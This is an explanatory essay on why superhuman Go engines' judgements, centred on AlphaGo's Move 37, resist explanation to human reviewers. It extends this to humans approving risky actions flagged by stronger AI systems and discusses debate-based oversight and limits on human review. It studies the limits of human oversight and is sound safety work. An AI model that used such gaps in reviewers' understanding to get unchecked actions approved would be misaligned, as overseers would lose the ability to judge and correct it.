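# Why an AI's explanation of a risky move can be beyond its human reviewer: the case of superhuman Go

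## What does it mean for a machine to flag a move and explain it?

Go engines are computer programs that play the board game Go. Since about 2017 the best of them have played far better than any person, and chess programs reached that level earlier. People now upload finished games to these engines for advice, and the software marks the moves that did damage. Often the player cannot work out why a marked move was bad, and the engine's only explanation is numbers and further moves. The same difficulty can arise wherever a person has to approve an action on the advice of a system that is better at the job than they are. Games are useful for studying this problem because researchers can measure how much stronger the machine is and can often check afterwards who was right.

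The central case is AlphaGo, an engine that Google DeepMind built. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, a South Korean professional with 18 international titles, by four games to one. Observers at first took AlphaGo's Move 37 in the second game for a mistake, according to ITPro's *‘A definitive preview of the AI era’*.

### Go and the engines that play it

Two players, Black and White, take turns placing stones on the 361 intersections, or points, of a 19 × 19 grid. Stones don't move once placed. The empty points directly next to a stone along the lines are its liberties. Stones of one colour that are next to each other along the lines form a chain and share their liberties. When the opponent fills a chain's last liberty, the whole chain is captured and removed from the board. The game ends when both players pass, and the player who holds more of the board wins, counting the points under their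 stones and the empty points their stones surround, called territory. (Japanese rules count a little differently but nearly always give the same winner.) Much of the skill lies in judging early which chains will survive and how much territory a loose ring of stones will eventually enclose.

No program can try every continuation. Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, estimate that a Go game has about 250 legal moves a turn and lasts about 150 turns, compared with about 35 moves and 80 turns in chess. Their program, AlphaGo, combined two neural networks with a search. The policy network takes a position and gives each legal move a probability. DeepMind first trained it to imitate human experts, using 30 million positions from an online server, and it learned to predict the expert's move 57% of the time. The value network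 outputs one number for a position, an estimate of who will win. DeepMind trained it on 30 million positions, each from a different game that the program had played against itself.

AlphaGo uses tree search to combine the policy network and the value network. Starting from the current position, it explores many possible continuations, choosing the move with the largest Q + u at each step. Q is the average result of the continuations that have already passed through that move. The bonus u is proportional to P/(1 + N), where P is the policy network's probability for the move and N is the number of visits so far. Leaving aside a factor common to all the moves, a move with P = 0.40 starts with a bonus of 0.40, which falls to 0.04 after nine visits. The search then keeps visiting the move only if its results are good. When a continuation reaches a new position, the value network rates it, and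 the program includes that rating in the averages of all the moves that led there. The 2016 version also played a fast, rough game to the end from each such position and combined the result with the network's rating. When time is up, AlphaGo plays the move with the most visits.

The search produces an average value for each move, which software usually displays as a percentage win rate, and a main line, which is the sequence of most-visited moves for both sides. Silver and colleagues published both for one move from an informal game against Fan Hui, the European champion, along with the policy network's probabilities and the share of the search that each candidate move received. Fan Hui did not play the reply that the main line predicted, but in his commentary after the game he said he preferred the predicted move.

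*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) described AlphaGo Zero, which merged the two networks into one and learned only by playing itself. Open-source engines of this kind followed, and anyone can now run one.

Because such an engine's network learned from the results of self-play, a 60% win rate is an estimate that the side to move would win roughly six games in ten if players of the engine's own strength took over both sides. The Go strategy blog Resigning in Sente (2022) sometimes departs from the engine's recommendation because the optimal move may not be the one most likely to win the game for a human amateur.

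### What a flag looks like

Suppose an engine estimates Black's chance of winning at 60%, Black plays a move, and the estimate falls to 40%. Review software marks the move as a mistake and shows what the engine would have played instead. In *Help understanding the computer analysis output*, a thread on a Go server's forum, Cyanriddle asked what the numbers on the board meant. Another user answered that a move labelled −8.0 lowers the player's chance of winning by 8 percentage points, from, say, 74.6% to 66.6%.

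Flagging a move requires a threshold for how large a fall in the evaluation counts as a mistake. AI Sensei's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the help page of a commercial review service, lists keys for setting this threshold and for switching between percentages and points of territory. The choice of unit matters because a player who is far ahead can lose ten points with little change in the win rate. *Learn from your mistakes*, from the chess site Lichess, uses winning chances for this reason, so a loss on the engine's scale that counts as a mistake in an equal position counts for much less in one that is already won or lost. *KaTrain*, a review and teaching program built on the open-source engine KataGo, uses points. It can also interrupt a practice game after a large enough mistake, let the player try again, and offer hints such as the expected refutation or the part of the board where the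 loss will occur.

None of these tools gives a reason in words. DeepMind's own teaching tool apparently didn't either. GamesBeat's *AlphaGo Teach coaches people to play Go like Google DeepMind’s AI* describes it as showing win probabilities, the line AlphaGo would play against itself, and popular human moves for comparison. AI Sensei's study guide, *From 10 Kyu to 5 Dan*, urges players to work out for themselves why the better move is better. *Advancing Human Understanding with Deep Learning Go AI Engines* (Egri-Nagy and Törmänen, 2022) compares the situation to having a teacher who does not speak and can only point.

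One *KaTrain* user described a position where he had to invade a large area and the program kept rejecting his moves. He could not find the one sequence that worked, and even with unlimited retries he grew tired of clicking through every empty point. The program's author conceded that players can play themselves into positions that only KataGo can get out of.

The idea of a flagged move extends easily to other work. A system examines a proposed action, such as a command to delete files or a change to a patient's dose, marks it as risky, and passes it to a human reviewer, who must approve or reject it. Go players mostly review games that are over, whereas this reviewer decides before anyone knows the outcome. A flag in Go software measures how much a move loses compared with the best alternative, so a player in a hopeless position can choose the best move at a 5% win rate and see no flag.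 Outside games, however, "risky" often means a small chance of something very bad, and a single average can obscure that chance unless somebody has decided how heavily to weigh it.

### Four things people call an explanation

If Black asks why the move that cost 20 percentage points was bad, the answer could take at least four forms.

A verdict is a judgement of a move, perhaps with a measure of how bad the move is. KaTrain's hint about where on the board the loss occurs makes the verdict more precise, but it is still a verdict because it doesn't give the cause.

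A line of play is a sequence of moves, such as Black playing here, White cutting there and Black extending. The listener can play it through and try other replies. But the line nearly always stops long before the end of the game, and the listener then needs a verdict on the last position, the end-of-line judgement. A beginner can see what went wrong if that position shows twenty black stones coming off the board, but not if it shows White with slightly better prospects in the centre. More computing makes the line longer, but only to a point. On AI Sensei's cheapest plan, the engine searches 50 continuations per move and displays lines of about 4 plies (a ply is one move by one player). On the most expensive plan, it searches 10,000 and displays about 18.

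A general reason in words names a motif, a feature that also matters in other positions, such as a group short of liberties. Human teachers rely heavily on motifs. The weakness of such reasons is that they are easy to produce. Most positions contain a weak group somewhere, so a sentence about it can be true and still have little to do with the fall from 60% to 40%.

An account of how the machine actually computed the number would list the positions the search visited, the values the network gave them, and the arithmetic that produced those values from the stones on the board. Engineers can record all of this. Egri-Nagy and Törmänen point out that people have complete access to an artificial network, down to single neurons, but not to a brain. They add that the network may not represent the game in any form a person can understand. The larger version of AlphaGo Zero passes each position through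 about 80 layers.

An explanation can help a player without accurately describing what the engine computed. For example, "Your corner group was short of liberties" may be exactly what Black needed to hear, even if the engine computed something else. A complete log of the computation would be accurate but useless to Black.

### Teaching and deciding

Explanations also serve different purposes, so they can be tested in different ways. One test is whether an explanation helps a student play better later without the engine. Another is whether it helps a reviewer make the right decision about the current move. An explanation that passes one test may fail the other.

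Egri-Nagy and Törmänen set three conditions for teaching: the teacher knows more than the student, the teacher can explain, and the student can comprehend. A Go engine meets the first condition but not the second, so in their view the student has to compensate by forming a hypothesis about why the game was lost before looking at the engine's output.

A reviewer with a reliable engine can reject every move that lowers the win rate by 20 points and nearly always be right, while learning almost nothing. Conversely, the advice "Keep your groups connected" will improve a beginner's results over a hundred games but mislead the same beginner when the right move gives a group up. Evidence that explanations help students is therefore weak evidence that they help reviewers.

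An explanation improves a reviewer's decision only if the reviewer does better with it than by simply obeying the flag, however satisfying it is to read. It can help the reviewer catch a wrong flag or notice something the engine's number leaves out, such as the fact that a human will have to play the rest of the game. In Go and chess, researchers can measure the improvement by using a stronger engine to score decisions made with the explanation and decisions made with only the verdict. In most other work, they cannot score decisions to reject an action, because nobody sees what the action would have done.

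### How far ahead the engines are

Players measure strength with Elo ratings, which the physicist Arpad Elo devised for chess. Only differences count. If player A has rating Ra and player B has rating Rb, A's expected score per game (a win counts 1, a draw ½) is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((Rb − Ra)/400))

For a player 400 points stronger, the exponent is −1, so E = 1/(1 + 0.1), or about 91%. For a player 800 points stronger, the exponent is −2, so E = 1/(1 + 0.01), or about 99%. Each additional 400 points multiplies the odds by ten.

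Silver and colleagues, in the AlphaGo Zero paper, rated the successive versions in a tournament at five seconds a move:

| Program | Elo rating | Record against people |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero | 5,185 | none reported |
| AlphaGo Master | 4,858 | 60–0 against top professionals online, January 2017 |
| AlphaGo Lee | 3,739 | 4–1 against Lee Sedol, March 2016 |
| AlphaGo Fan | 3,144 | 5–0 against Fan Hui, October 2015 |
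| AlphaGo Zero's network without search | 3,055 | none reported |

The formula is reasonably accurate here. It predicts a score of 87% from the 327-point gap between Zero and Master, and in a separate match with two hours a side Zero won 89 games out of 100. The bottom row shows that with no lookahead, playing only the move its network rates highest, AlphaGo Zero comes close to the version that beat a European champion. Search adds another 2,130 points. Some of the engine's strength thus comes from judgements that are not based on any line of play.

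The paper gives no ratings for people, so their places on the scale are partly guesswork. Lee Sedol won one of his five games against AlphaGo, which corresponds to a gap of about 240 points and would put him near 3,500, though five games are very little evidence. The blog post *Truth from Zero* (2017) puts AlphaGo Zero more than 1,500 points above the best humans, which places them below 3,700. A chart by Google DeepMind (2017) shows Crazy Stone, an older commercial program, at about 1,900, and Silver and colleagues described the best programs of that generation as strong amateurs. They also equated one amateur rank with roughly 230 points, so a club player five ranks weaker than Crazy Stone would be near 750. On these figures, AlphaGo Zero is about as far above the best professionals as they are above a strong amateur.

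These comparisons are rough because the ratings come from different pools. Adding 500 points to every player in a pool would leave all its predictions unchanged, so a rating is meaningful only relative to players linked by games, either directly or through shared opponents. DeepMind's pool consisted almost entirely of programs. Silver and colleagues added the match results against Fan Hui and Lee Sedol because self-play alone made the ratings unrealistically high, but those matches included only ten games. Handicap games provide a check that does not depend on Elo. In *Go Lives*, Lantz reports that the engine FineArt gives professionals a two-stone head start, worth about 18 or 19 points of territory, and still wins about 90% of the games, slightly fewer against the very best players. Those are casual games, however, played at a minute a move.

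## Why could no expert explain Move 37 when it was played?

In March 2016 AlphaGo was still close enough to the best human players that Lee Sedol won one of their five games. Yet in the second game, on 10 March, AlphaGo played Move 37, and professionals could not tell whether it was brilliant or a blunder. The move has since become the usual example of a machine's decision that experts cannot follow. But some of what people now say about it is wrong, and the errors affect how much we can conclude from it.

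### The position after 36 moves

Go players count the lines of the board inwards from the edge, which is the first line. After 36 moves, AlphaGo, playing Black, had stones along most of the top and a loose row along the bottom. Lee, playing White, held the lower right corner and had two stones further up the right side. With move 36, he placed another stone between the corner and that pair, on the fourth line.

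AlphaGo replied with a shoulder hit, a stone placed diagonally next to an enemy stone, on the side nearer the centre, to press it towards the edge. It played the stone on the fifth line, halfway up the board, at P10.

Shoulder hits against a stone on the third line are ordinary. The defender usually pushes along the third line and gets the two empty points beneath each new stone, while the attacker gets a wall facing the centre. Against a stone on the fourth line, the defender pushes along that line and gets three points beneath each new stone. Players traditionally thought this was too much to give away for the wall, because territory in the centre is hard to enclose.

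The convention had exceptions even then. In emeraldemon's forum thread *Lee Sedol vs. Google DeepMind*, which ran while people were still trying to understand the game, the user RobertJasiek thought the Japanese professional Takemiya would have approved of the move. Takemiya liked to build in the centre and had played even higher, on the sixth line, which gave his opponents fourth-line territory.

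### What people said during the game

Lee was out of the room smoking when AlphaGo played Move 37, according to Coconote's *Exploring Go, AI, and AlphaGo's Impact*, a transcript of a 2017 documentary about the match. RealKM's *How Google's AlphaGo Beat a Go World Champion* says he walked out after seeing the move, which doesn't fit the film.

Michael Redmond, who was giving the English commentary, was a professional of the top rank, 9 dan. He put the stone on his demonstration board and then moved it, because he assumed that someone had relayed the wrong point. *Stonefight at the Goke Corral*, by a live spectator, also reports that Redmond took the move for a transmission error.

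In the broadcasts excerpted in the documentary, one speaker thought Move 37 was a mistake. Another said that people would never play there: "It's just bad. We don't know why." A third gave the conventional objection, that the stone was too high, and a fourth found the move exciting but couldn't tell whether it was good. These reactions contradict RealKM's description of the move's cleverness as immediately apparent.

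The professionals had a strong sense, built up over thousands of games, that Move 37 was wrong. Strikingly, an expert said "We don't know why" about this judgment, and some of the professionals could defend it no better than AlphaGo could defend the move.

A user called Shenoute wrote on the forum about reading that Gu Li, one of China's leading professionals, and some colleagues had laughed at one of AlphaGo's moves. Shenoute wasn't sure the move was Move 37, so the story is weak evidence. Another user replied that Gu Li might have to reconsider.

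Fan Hui, the European champion, was at the match as a referee, and his first reaction in the film is shock. He then reasoned that people might think the move bad, but that this was no reason for AlphaGo not to play it. A little later he described how it made all the earlier black stones work together, like a network. Fan was unusually well placed to change his mind, because no other professional in the building had comparable practice with AlphaGo's style. After losing 5–0 to an earlier version, he had joined DeepMind as an adviser and played the program morning and afternoon to look for weaknesses.

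Lee took more than 12 minutes to reply, when one or two would have been normal. Some of that may have been the end of his cigarette break. Still, each player had only two hours before overtime, and Google's *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* (2016) records that both used all of it. Lee played directly against the new stone, AlphaGo extended, and Lee jumped out towards the centre. At move 41 AlphaGo left the area, and the next 21 moves were all in the left half of the board, so anyone hoping to judge Move 37 by what followed had to wait.

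The commentators had one general explanation for strange moves. A member of the DeepMind team explained on the broadcast that AlphaGo maximises its chance of winning and ignores the margin, so a slow-looking move may mean that it is ahead. An Younggil, an 8-dan professional, later suggested reading AlphaGo's slack-looking moves this way. Commentators had called one of these, move 167, a blatant mistake. But the explanation was little help at Move 37, because commentators have to know who is leading to tell a sign of a lead from a real error, and the professionals didn't know. According to the American Go E-Journal, Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, said that AlphaGo was confident of winning from about the middle of the game, while the commentators could not tell which side was ahead.

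That gap limits how much AlphaGo's main line could have explained, even if DeepMind had put it on the screen. The line would have ended in a position that AlphaGo rated as a likely win for Black, and the professionals would have had to take that judgement on trust. They already could not see that Black was doing well in the positions in front of them, which AlphaGo also rated as good for Black.

### What "one in 10,000" measures

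Google announced after the match that, on its data, Move 37 had a 1 in 10,000 chance "of being played by a human". In the documentary, David Silver of DeepMind describes finding this number when he looked inside AlphaGo to see how it had rated the move. The number is AlphaGo's prediction of human behaviour, which it learned from the online games of strong amateurs. Strictly, then, the figure applies to players like them, although the professional commentators agreed almost unanimously that nobody would have chosen the move.

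There were 325 empty points on the board, so someone who knew nothing about Go and spread their guesses evenly would give each point a probability of about 0.3%. AlphaGo's estimate for P10 was 0.01%, about thirty times lower, so the network had learned that people actively avoid such a move.

The one in 10,000 figure does not show whether Move 37 was good. Google gave the same figure for Lee's Move 78 in the fourth game, which led to his only win, but many useless moves would score as low.

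The figure does help show how AlphaGo came to play the move. If the search used this estimate as its starting probability P, the search bonus, P/(1 + N), would start at 0.0001 for Move 37. A conventional move with P = 0.40 would keep a larger bonus until the search had visited it about 4,000 times. So for Move 37 to end up with the most visits, the continuations after it had to look better on average than those after the moves people prefer. One part of the program predicted what a human would do, while the case for doing something else came from thousands of evaluations in another part. Silver could read off the prediction as a single number, but the only equally short summary of the evaluations was their average.

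### Explanations that came after the win

Two very strong players disagreed about who had been winning the game. Lee, who resigned after 211 moves, said that AlphaGo had played a nearly perfect game and that he had never felt ahead. An Younggil thought that control had changed hands several times before the endgame. He called Move 37 a rare and intriguing shoulder hit and Lee's reply exquisite.

Explanations in words appeared almost at once. *AlphaGo Don't Care* (Kierulf, 2016), a blog post dated the day of the game, connects Move 37 to two earlier AlphaGo moves. At move 15, AlphaGo played a peep, a stone that threatens to cut between two enemy stones, forcing the opponent to connect them. Professionals usually leave this peep until much later, and never play it before extending along the bottom. AlphaGo played it early, extended at move 29, and then, in Kierulf's account, made the plan work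 with the shoulder hit at move 37. AlphaGo, playing Black, even got about ten points of territory there.

This explanation is better than "the stones form a network" because it names particular stones and a result that anyone can count. It also fits the game record, in which AlphaGo returned to the right side at move 63 with a stone next to the one at P10, and added another a little below at move 69. But Kierulf already knew that Black had won when he wrote. If the ten points had gone to White, the same plan would have been just as easy to describe as a failure.

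American Go E-Journal's *DeepMind Publishes AlphaGo-Lee Sedol Commentaries After “Exhaustive Analysis”* (2016) describes how Gu Li went over the match again that year, when he and another Chinese champion, Zhou Ruiyang, worked with Fan Hui on commentaries on all five games. The commentaries include AlphaGo's assessments from during play, so within six months three professionals had reviewed the match with numbers that no commentator had on the day. Those numbers help establish who was ahead and when, but on their own they aren't enough to explain what about the position gave that player the lead. By 2017 Zhou was saying, in remarks that DeepMind (2017) collected, that no move felt impossible any more. He was describing a new willingness to experiment, which he could have had while knowing very little about why Move 37 worked.

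Redmond returned to the game in *AlphaGo to Zero*, a 2020 video review. One viewer's comment on it describes a rare case where a professional's explanation seems to have worked, although it concerns another part of the game. In the fight at the lower left, Black let White save some stones and came out with a group that looked heavy, meaning awkward to defend and a big loss if abandoned. According to this viewer, the Japanese professional Takao Shinji thought at the time that the result clearly favoured White and could not see what AlphaGo was trying to achieve, and the viewer had felt the same. Redmond pointed to a squeeze from the centre that made the black group an asset, which the viewer found the most convincing verbal case for Black's side of the exchange. This is only one person's report, but it suggests that some of what baffled experts in March 2016 had a reason that could be stated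 in a sentence once somebody had found it.

### What later engines make of the move

AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019) ran the game through KataGo, which would have made one other exchange first and then played the same move. So a different program, with different training, supports AlphaGo's choice, and the professionals who called the move bad were mistaken.

The popular story goes further. In March 2026, for the tenth anniversary of the match, the South Korean newspaper Kyunghyang Shinmun reported that Hassabis had singled out Move 37 as the moment when AlphaGo went beyond imitating human experts. The article also said that the move turned out to have decided the game.

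David Wu, KataGo's main developer, rates the move much more modestly. He says that, by the standards of modern engines, the evaluation hardly changes at Move 37 or over the next few moves. He considers Lee's answer fine and says both players had other options that were about equally good.

The engine's estimate barely changed after Move 37, but this is weaker evidence against the move's reputation than it seems. The estimate is already based on strong play from both sides, so even the best move normally leaves it roughly where it was. Only a move that the engine had overlooked can raise it much. The alternatives are stronger evidence, because if several other moves were about as good, AlphaGo would have had much the same chance of winning without Move 37.

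Wu also reports that a recent KataGo network gives the move a probability of about 25% before any search. AlphaGo's one in 10,000 was a prediction of what a person would do, while KataGo's figure is the network's own first preference, learned largely from self-play. A modern network proposes the move immediately, and the search only has to confirm that nothing is wrong with it. This casts doubt on the common idea that the machine found Move 37 by calculating further than any human could, at least for the engines that would play it now.

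### Is there an explanation to be had?

Wu was replying to someone who had never played Go and wanted Move 37 explained from scratch. The questioner offered $50, or perhaps $100 for an exceptionally good answer, and was prepared to study for up to eight hours. They hoped that afterwards they could look at several similar boards, pick out those where a move like this would be a good idea, point to the right spot, and explain why.

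The questioner thought that understanding generally grows fairly smoothly with effort, even in very hard subjects. It takes years to become an expert in quantum computing, but a half-hour video can give a rough idea of Grover's algorithm, a method for searching with a quantum computer. Most strategies that AI systems have discovered also seem easy enough to follow once explained. Move 37 was the nearest thing to a counterexample, which is why the questioner wanted it explained. If even that move could be explained, requiring future systems to use only strategies that people can understand might sacrifice little.

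Wu doubted that this could work for Move 37. He distinguishes sharp positions, where the result depends on a precise sequence and one wrong step loses a group, from smooth ones, where many moves are plausible and the differences between them are small. Engines are far better than people at smooth positions. They are weakest at sharp tactics, where professionals can still occasionally out-calculate them. Move 37 was played in a smooth position. There were no critical tactics to solve, and the shapes that each continuation would produce were fairly obvious. It was hard to judge whether those shapes would be good to have over the next 50 to 100 moves.

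No line of play can settle that. Even with only three sensible moves a turn, there are about 7 × 10²³ possible continuations over 50 moves, and Wu thinks that even engines could not settle it by brute force. In the first game of the match, DeepMind's staff saw AlphaGo search 50 or 60 moves ahead along its deepest lines. That only just reaches the low end of Wu's range, and the program still had to estimate who stood better at the end of each line.

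Wu therefore expects that any explanation in words would mostly just stop people asking. Professionals today may well have a different feeling about such moves, but in his view they got it by practising with engines and absorbing the feedback, and mostly not from reasons they could state. A long-time player who answered the same request said more bluntly that you just have to play a lot to understand the move. Wu is a strong amateur, not a professional, so he may underrate what a gifted teacher could do, but he has spent a great deal of time looking at engine analysis.

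Wu doesn't think Move 37 was different in kind from surprising human moves. Top professionals also find moves that strong amateurs would never consider, and they find them by the same sort of intuition. That fits the questioner's smooth curve quite well, but the two disagree about how steep the curve is and whether reading can replace playing. The analogy with Grover's algorithm is weak on the second question, because the algorithm has a short derivation that a learner can check step by step, and nobody has produced anything like that for P10.

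The questioner's proposed test would be a good way to find out who is right. A reader of Kierulf's post or Fan's commentary could look at ten boards with a possible fifth-line shoulder hit, pick the ones where it works, and compare the answers with KataGo's. If the explanation contains the real reason, the reader should do better than someone who has seen only the verdict. None of the explanations of Move 37 described here came with such a test.

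Ten years later, anyone with a computer can confirm that the move was good, and many players would no longer find it shocking, but human players still mostly can't match the judgement behind it. Lantz reports that in 2026 the leading South Korean professional Shin Jinseo beat KataGo by two games to one, but with a two-stone handicap in his favour.

### From a good move to a risky one

If AlphaGo had needed Redmond's approval to play Move 37, he would probably have rejected it, since on the day he took the stone off the board without being asked. If Wu is right that other moves were about as good, a human veto would have done little harm in this famous case of an unexplained machine decision. A reviewer who rejects every odd-looking proposal may do quite well where several moves are about equally good, and badly only where the odd move is the only one that works.

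Explaining why a move is risky is different from explaining Move 37. The evaluation stayed level at Move 37, so an explanation had to show why a strange move was no worse than a normal one. When an engine flags a risky move, the evaluation has fallen, and there may be a definite problem to point to. If the danger is immediate, the engine can show a refutation that ends in captured stones, which even a weak player will understand. But if the danger is slow, such as a wall that proves to face the wrong way sixty moves later, the reviewer is in the same position as the commentators in Seoul, who couldn't explain Move 37 when it was played. We can't tell from one move in one game how often dangers are slow.

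The same division probably exists in other work. Looking one step ahead is enough to see the danger in a command that deletes the only copy of a database, but not in a change to a hospital's procedures that slowly makes staff less careful.

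## Why do the reasons for a superhuman move not fit into a short account?

The case against a Go move branches because both players have a choice at every turn. A complete explanation has to follow each branch to a position the listener can judge, and there can be thousands of branches behind a single win percentage. Even an engine with perfect English would have to explain them all.

### Counting the lines

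Suppose Black has played a flagged move and a sceptical reviewer wants to know why it loses. The engine shows White's best reply. The reviewer points to a defence, the engine shows how White answers it, and the reviewer points to another. The explanation needs only one good move at each of White's turns, but it has to deal with every defence at Black's turns, because a single one that works would save the move. A complete explanation of why the move loses is therefore a set of lines, each ending in a position judged lost for Black.

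Programmers call such a set a solution tree. *A Novel Approach to Solving Goal-Achieving Problems for Board Games* (Shih, Wu and colleagues, 2021) defines it as a tree with one move at each turn of the player trying to prove something, and every legal move at each turn of the opponent. *Research Re* (2024), a work on game-tree search, interprets it as a strategy for one player.

Its size depends on how many turns each player gets. Let b be the number of legal moves at each turn and d the number of plies after the flagged move. White replies first, so Black gets ⌊d/2⌋ turns, which is d/2 rounded down. The tree grows by a factor of b at each of Black's turns and doesn't grow at White's. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on game-playing programs, gives this alternation as the reason why only half the depth counts. Showing that the flagged move loses therefore takes

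b^⌊d/2⌋ lines.

To show that the move is safe, the explanation has to cover everything White might try, with one good answer from Black each time. White gets ⌈d/2⌉ turns, which is d/2 rounded up, so this takes

b^⌈d/2⌉ lines.

At 250 moves a turn, Go has almost a trillion possible lines only five plies deep. Refuting a move takes 250², or 62,500, of those lines, while proving it safe takes 250³, or 15,625,000.

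The second number is larger only because White has three turns in five plies and Black has two. Over six plies the counts would be equal. Even then, warnings are usually easier to explain than reassurances, because a refutation can stop as soon as White captures Black's stones, while a proof of safety has to follow every attack until it fails.

A flag compares the move with the best alternative, so a full reason would also have to show that the alternative works against any reply by White. Without that, the reviewer can't tell a mistake from the least bad move in a lost position.

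A line of play can be long and still easy to explain. In a ladder, White attacks a black chain so that it has one liberty left. Black extends the chain to gain a second liberty, White takes one away again, and the stones zigzag across the board until they reach the edge and White captures the chain. Black has a couple of hundred legal moves at every turn, but White can answer all of them except the extension by capturing the chain. That leaves one defence to consider each time, so the number of lines doesn't grow with the length of the ladder. A single line of perhaps forty plies explains the whole sequence, and beginners can follow it.

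Such positions can be hard for engines too. Shih, Wu and colleagues (2025) mention in *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* that ELF OpenGo, a strong open-source engine, often mishandled ladders.

### Where the listener can stop

Nobody needs to see absurd defences refuted, so 250 is far too high for most listeners. Suppose only three defences are worth considering at each of Black's turns. The length of the explanation then depends on how soon the listener can see that Black is lost. A listener who can see this after 10 plies needs 3⁵, or 243, lines, which take about two hours at half a minute each. One who needs 20 plies has to see 3¹⁰, or 59,049, lines, which take about 490 hours. In this model, every two extra plies triple the length of the explanation. These numbers are an illustration and don't come from a study of real players.

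The engine can stop searching a line very early because its value network evaluates a position without looking ahead. The search behind a move can therefore consist of fairly few lines that end in evaluations a person can't make. To explain the move to a person, somebody has to replace each of those evaluations with further lines until the person can judge the resulting positions. The engine may never have searched those further lines, so a better interface may not be able to display them.

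The listener also has to judge every final position correctly, because a refutation fails if it overlooks one defence. If a listener is right about 99% of final positions and the errors are independent, the chance of being right about all 243 is about 9%. This figure is rough, since real errors are probably not independent. Programmers have studied a similar effect in their own software. According to *Learning to Play*, repeatedly picking the best of several noisy evaluations tends to magnify the noise, and in theory a deeper search can give a worse answer, though this seldom happens in practice.

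### How much a concept can save

One objection to this arithmetic is that it leaves out general concepts, which compress many lines into a few words. Go teachers say "that group is dead" instead of reciting 243 lines, and a good student agrees.

Life-and-death problems show how large the compression can be. These puzzles, usually set in a corner of the board, ask whether a surrounded group can avoid capture. Shih and colleagues ran two versions of a solver on problems from a dictionary by the champion Cho Chikun. The solver accepts a group as safe only when the opponent could not capture it even with unlimited moves in a row. On one problem that experienced players don't find difficult, one version searched 184,990 positions, and the other, which could reuse patterns it had already solved, searched 90,649. These totals include dead ends, so the finished proof is smaller, but no human solver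 looks at anything like that many positions. An experienced player presumably recognises a safe shape long before it meets the solver's strict test, and wastes no time on hopeless attacks.

Two of the solver's techniques work much like a teacher's concepts. After proving that White lives, the solver marks the zone of points that the proof depends on. Black moves outside the zone don't affect the proof, so a single white reply answers all of them. The solver can also store the stones inside a zone as a pattern and reuse the result whenever the pattern recurs, whatever the rest of the board looks like. In one corner problem, this reduced the search from 373,086 positions to 12,566.

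A stored pattern can replace lines of play because it guarantees that the group lives wherever the pattern appears. Most of the motifs that people use to judge the whole board have no such guarantee. For example, "a wall facing a weak group is valuable" is often true but has many exceptions. It can suggest which lines to read, but the listener still has to read them to find out whether this position is an exception.

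Even with these techniques, the solver finished only 83 of the 106 problems within five minutes each. All 106 came from a book for human players, and each was about whether particular stones could survive. Move 37 raised a question about the whole board that had no yes-or-no answer. Wu thinks players learn to judge such questions mostly by practice.

### Accepting a sample

A listener might also accept less than the full set of lines. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, agree that the reason for a good Go move is the entire tree of continuations, which is too large to show anyone. They also think that nobody much weaker than AlphaZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaGo Zero, could judge one of its moves directly. But a second copy of AlphaZero could play the best countermove, and the two copies could play on to the end of the game. Even a novice could then see who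 won, and because strong opponents chose the moves on both sides, that one line is evidence about the whole tree.

This is the strongest reply to the line-count argument, because the reviewer follows one line instead of thousands and counts points at the end instead of judging the position. It works very well for a ladder, which ends the same way every time. It works less well when the flagged move has only changed the odds. Suppose the reviewer wants to know whether Black's chance of winning is now 40% or still 60%. One game is weak evidence, since Black often wins from a 40% position. If the games vary independently and the reviewer goes by who wins more of them, getting the right answer 95% of the time takes about 65 games. Telling 49.5% from 50.5% equally reliably takes about 27,000.

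After all those games, the reviewer would know that the move was slightly bad but still not know why. They would have another win rate, much like the one the engine displayed at the start. It could still help a reviewer who distrusts the value network, because finished games are scored without its estimates. But the win rate is only reliable if both sides played well, which a novice can't check.

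### Sharp and diffuse risks

A risk is sharp if a concrete sequence refutes the move, and diffuse if the move makes things slightly worse across a great many continuations, none of them decisive. Stones caught in a working ladder face a sharp risk. The risk is diffuse when a wall will be a little less useful than it looks in most of the ways the game might go. Removing any one of those continuations from the search would hardly change the win rate, so the engine has no particular line to show, and the problem shows up only in the value network's lower estimates.

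People can usually follow the explanation of a sharp risk if there are few defences and the damage is plain at the end. But even a fight with a definite outcome can take too many lines to explain. If it lasts 20 plies and the defender has three reasonable moves at each of ten turns, there are 59,049 lines. How much needs explaining also depends on the reviewer, because a professional may see at a glance that a group is dead where an amateur has to watch the capture. As risks become more diffuse, however, a reviewer's strength helps less, and when only the engine can make the judgement, no human reviewer is strong enough.

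Software that flags bad moves can also miss damage spread over many small mistakes. If Black makes twenty moves that each lower the win rate by one percentage point, it falls from 60% to 40%, but software that flags only drops of five points or more flags none of them. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Eliezer Yudkowsky on AlphaGo’s Wins*, suspected that Lee Sedol had lost the early games of his match against AlphaGo in this way. Professionals who thought a game was even until it turned in AlphaGo's favour may have missed a steady decline from slightly imperfect moves. Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, drafted the essay after the second game. When AlphaGo played badly and lost the fourth, he added that this had at least partly invalidated what he had written.

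Outside games, there is often no opponent choosing the worst reply, so an explanation may have to cover fewer possibilities. To show that an action is risky, it may be enough to describe one plausible way it could go wrong and why people's defences would not prevent it. If a system flags a command that deletes a database and the reviewer answers that there is a backup, the system can complete its explanation briefly by pointing out that the backup is on the same disk.

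If a change to a hospital's procedures raises the complication rate from 2.0% to 2.3%, nobody can name the patients it will harm, and each complication could have happened under the old procedures. Doctors can detect such a diffuse risk by counting outcomes in a large trial, which can give them good evidence of the risk without explaining how it arises. But a trial takes time, and someone has to carry out the questionable action many times first.

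### Too little search or too little knowledge?

Yudkowsky thinks reading more lines would close only part of the gap between engine and reviewer. People fail to predict AlphaGo's moves partly because it considers more possibilities than they have time for. But he argues that even after seeing a move, they can't see why it works, because they lack the knowledge to foresee its consequences. He calls this strong cognitive uncontainability.

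He imagines, as a comparison, people in the 11th century who want to cool a house. They have enough computing power to consider vast numbers of designs but must evaluate them with the knowledge of their time. They might see the point of letting water evaporate indoors, by analogy with sweat. If they found a diagram of an air conditioner, they would throw it out because they don't know how pressure and heat are related. More computing power to generate designs would not help them.

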